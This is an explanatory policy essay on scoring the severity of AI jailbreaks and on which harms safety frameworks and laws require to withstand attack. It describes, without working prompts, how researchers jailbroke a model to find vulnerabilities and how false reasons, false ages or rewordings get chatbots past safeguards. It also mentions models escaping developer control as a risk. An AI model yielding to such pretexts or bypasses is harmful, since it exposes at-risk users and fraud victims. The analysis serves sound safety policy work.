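The cyber margin shrank too. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, says that programmers can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the drop comes from more precise classifiers, and part from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. That is much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, and the ability helped trigger a worldwide suspension. Within months, Anthropic was advertising it as a feature. Anthropic still blocks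 the writing of exploits and says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no common way to say how bad Amazon's jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and an evaluator scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

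1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
2. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero.

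The evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one. Adding scores is reasonable on a logarithmic scale like this because it amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, as the expected-harm formula does. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores, just as multiplying by zero gives zero.

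Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same vulnerability today, the level is 0, because every scanner already detects it.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would apparently get level 0, since every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration and several could find the vulnerabilities. A scale that vindicates the company that drafted it warrants a little caution. The underlying idea is still sound, because it is the same as marginal risk, which researchers had proposed long before the dispute.

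It also has the same weakness, because the result depends on the baseline. If one jailbreak works on two equally capable new models, each company can point to the other's model and score the jailbreak of its own at zero. An evaluator could avoid this by recording a second score against the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

Evaluators can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak yields an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, if nobody can fix it soon, or if it becomes worse in combination with another one. This rule guards against a company playing down its own failures, but it doesn't help much if the company gave a low score for capability gain to begin with.

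It therefore matters who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers grade reports about their own models, often with rubrics that outsiders cannot read. They want an independent clearinghouse to score jailbreaks, notify every affected company and publish statistics, much as one has done for ordinary software since 1988. They have an interest in the matter, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But Barton-Cooper's experience supports their case, because a severity scale is of no use if nobody reads the report. He reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

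In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took up the idea by proposing a rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### What the scale leaves out

None of the four criteria measures how many people would be harmed. A vulnerability in software that runs on a thousand computers could score the same as an equally obscure one in software that runs on a billion. The number of victims matters only if an evaluator decides to raise the level afterward, so the most important difference between two attacks is left to the evaluator's discretion. The criteria do reflect the number of attackers indirectly, because more people can use a jailbreak that is public and easy to apply.

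The scale also does not account for harm to the person using the model. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar work on other catastrophic risks, and a company might use the same four criteria for everything. For example, a one-sentence pretext might get a chatbot to discuss suicide methods with a teenager. The information is in libraries and on websites, so the capability gain is close to zero and scoring stops there, even though the answer could contribute to a death. For this kind of harm, an evaluator should ask how likely a person at risk is to act on the answer, which has little to do with what they could have learned from other tools.

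The scale also omits the downsides of blocking a jailbreak, which a company has to weigh against its severity. A company that treats every level 2 jailbreak as urgent may keep adding classifiers until programmers or nurses stop using the model.

### Which harms have to withstand attack

Most large developers have a written policy for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve in 2025, and the companies have revised several of them since. The policies share a basic method, in which the developer names a dangerous capability, tests whether a new model has it, and adds stronger safeguards if it does. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves autonomously, but not against suicide, emotional dependence,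 or sexualized images.

| Document | Harms that call for safeguards against attackers | Where everyday harm comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Separate tests and usage rules |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Separate tests and usage rules |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 version) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation | Separate product rules |
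| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Mostly other parts of EU law |
| UK institute's principles for evaluating safeguards | Whatever misuse the developer names | Outside their scope |

The three company policies and the EU Code also cover dangers that need no human attacker, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic's voluntary policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum covers advanced cyberattacks in its published frameworks, though a company may handle them in a separate document.

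Effort on attack testing follows the same division. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system met the goal in October, after a comparison with bounties on the biological classifiers. This focus makes sense given the risk of a pandemic, but it also means that a jailbreak affecting teenagers is less likely to have hundreds of people and an automated system looking for it.

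The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, calls for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The AI Act itself addresses some harm from ordinary use. It bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban can apply even if no one attacks the system, but a chatbot that gives a desperate teenager a bad answer may not be exploiting them.

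Under the UK AI Security Institute's February 2025 principles, a developer states which misuse its safeguards should prevent and which attackers they should stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans to test them again after release, and then justifies its conclusion that all this is enough. The principles don't set a passing score. A developer could apply the same steps to teenagers who lie about their age, but the principles concern misuse, so a developer following them may not think of the user as the person in danger.

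These documents cover which harms matter in much more detail than how much resistance is enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Without a quantitative threshold, a company can declare its safeguards sufficient whether they withstand an expert attacker for seven hours or seventy.

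### Rules for ordinary use

California covers the subject in two laws, both in effect since January 2026. One of them, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. That definition could cover one attack that seriously injured 51 people, but it would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 500 separate deaths in a year.

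SB 243 concerns companion chatbots, which meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship with them. Their operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law sets no standard for resistance to jailbreaks.

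From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. That number will be easy to misread. OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so his conversations would score very well on this measure. The share of dangerous questions that the chatbot answered badly would be far more useful, though much harder to count. The rules for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so they don't cover teenagers whom a system mistakes for adults.

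The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI. The inquiry is meant to gather information and is not in itself an accusation.

When the FTC accuses a company of an unfair practice, it has to apply a test that resembles the expected-harm calculation. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial, which is nearly the reverse of SB 53's focus on a single incident. For chatbots, the hard question will be whether users could have avoided the harm. A company could argue, as OpenAI did about Adam Raine,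 that someone who gets around a safeguard is responsible for the result.

### Harms that fall between the rules

There are good reasons to demand more resistance to attack for biological weapons than for bad advice about dieting. One success with a pathogen could kill more people than years of bad advice. Resistance is also hard to achieve. Protecting Fable 5 took a much larger team and thousands of hours of testing, and it meant blocking a great many questions. If Anthropic had blocked conversations about sadness as broadly, people in distress would have lost the chance to talk, and many of them would have been no safer. Most vulnerable users never try to get past safeguards, so better default behavior is the protection they need most.

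The division becomes hard to defend when developers test everyday harms without any adversarial pressure. Suppose a chatbot answers a dangerous question from a person at risk 2% of the time, but 30% of the time if the person adds a false reason for asking. If one in ten people at risk gives such a reason, the overall failure rate is 4.8%, and nearly two-thirds of the failures involve a false reason. A test of default behavior alone would measure only 2%. Finding the rest would take little effort, because it requires a few extra sentences rather than seven hours of an expert's time.

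Other harms, most clearly fraud, come from persistent attackers but are too small to count as catastrophes. A swindler has good reason to keep trying until a model cooperates, and can then use the same jailbreak to target thousands of victims. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or something similar, so any protection must come from other safeguards. SB 53 is unlikely to apply, since each theft is a separate incident, and a companion-chatbot law would not cover fraud. The FTC can pursue the swindlers, but it is less clear when it could hold the model's developer responsible.

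Stalking, sexualized images of real people and most violence against individuals are in a similar position. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was not a state-backed attacker with a pathogen and, as far as the flagged conversations show, was not just someone who needed a crisis line. The Take It Down Act applies to people who publish fake sexual images, but only after the model has helped them.

For these harms, a sensible standard would be that the safeguard withstands a modest effort to get around it. A developer might test whether it survives ten rewordings of a request, a false age or purpose, and any jailbreak that has been public for a month. A determined expert would still get through, but most of the people who made sexualized images with Grok, and at least some of those who got dangerous answers about suicide, needed far less effort than that.
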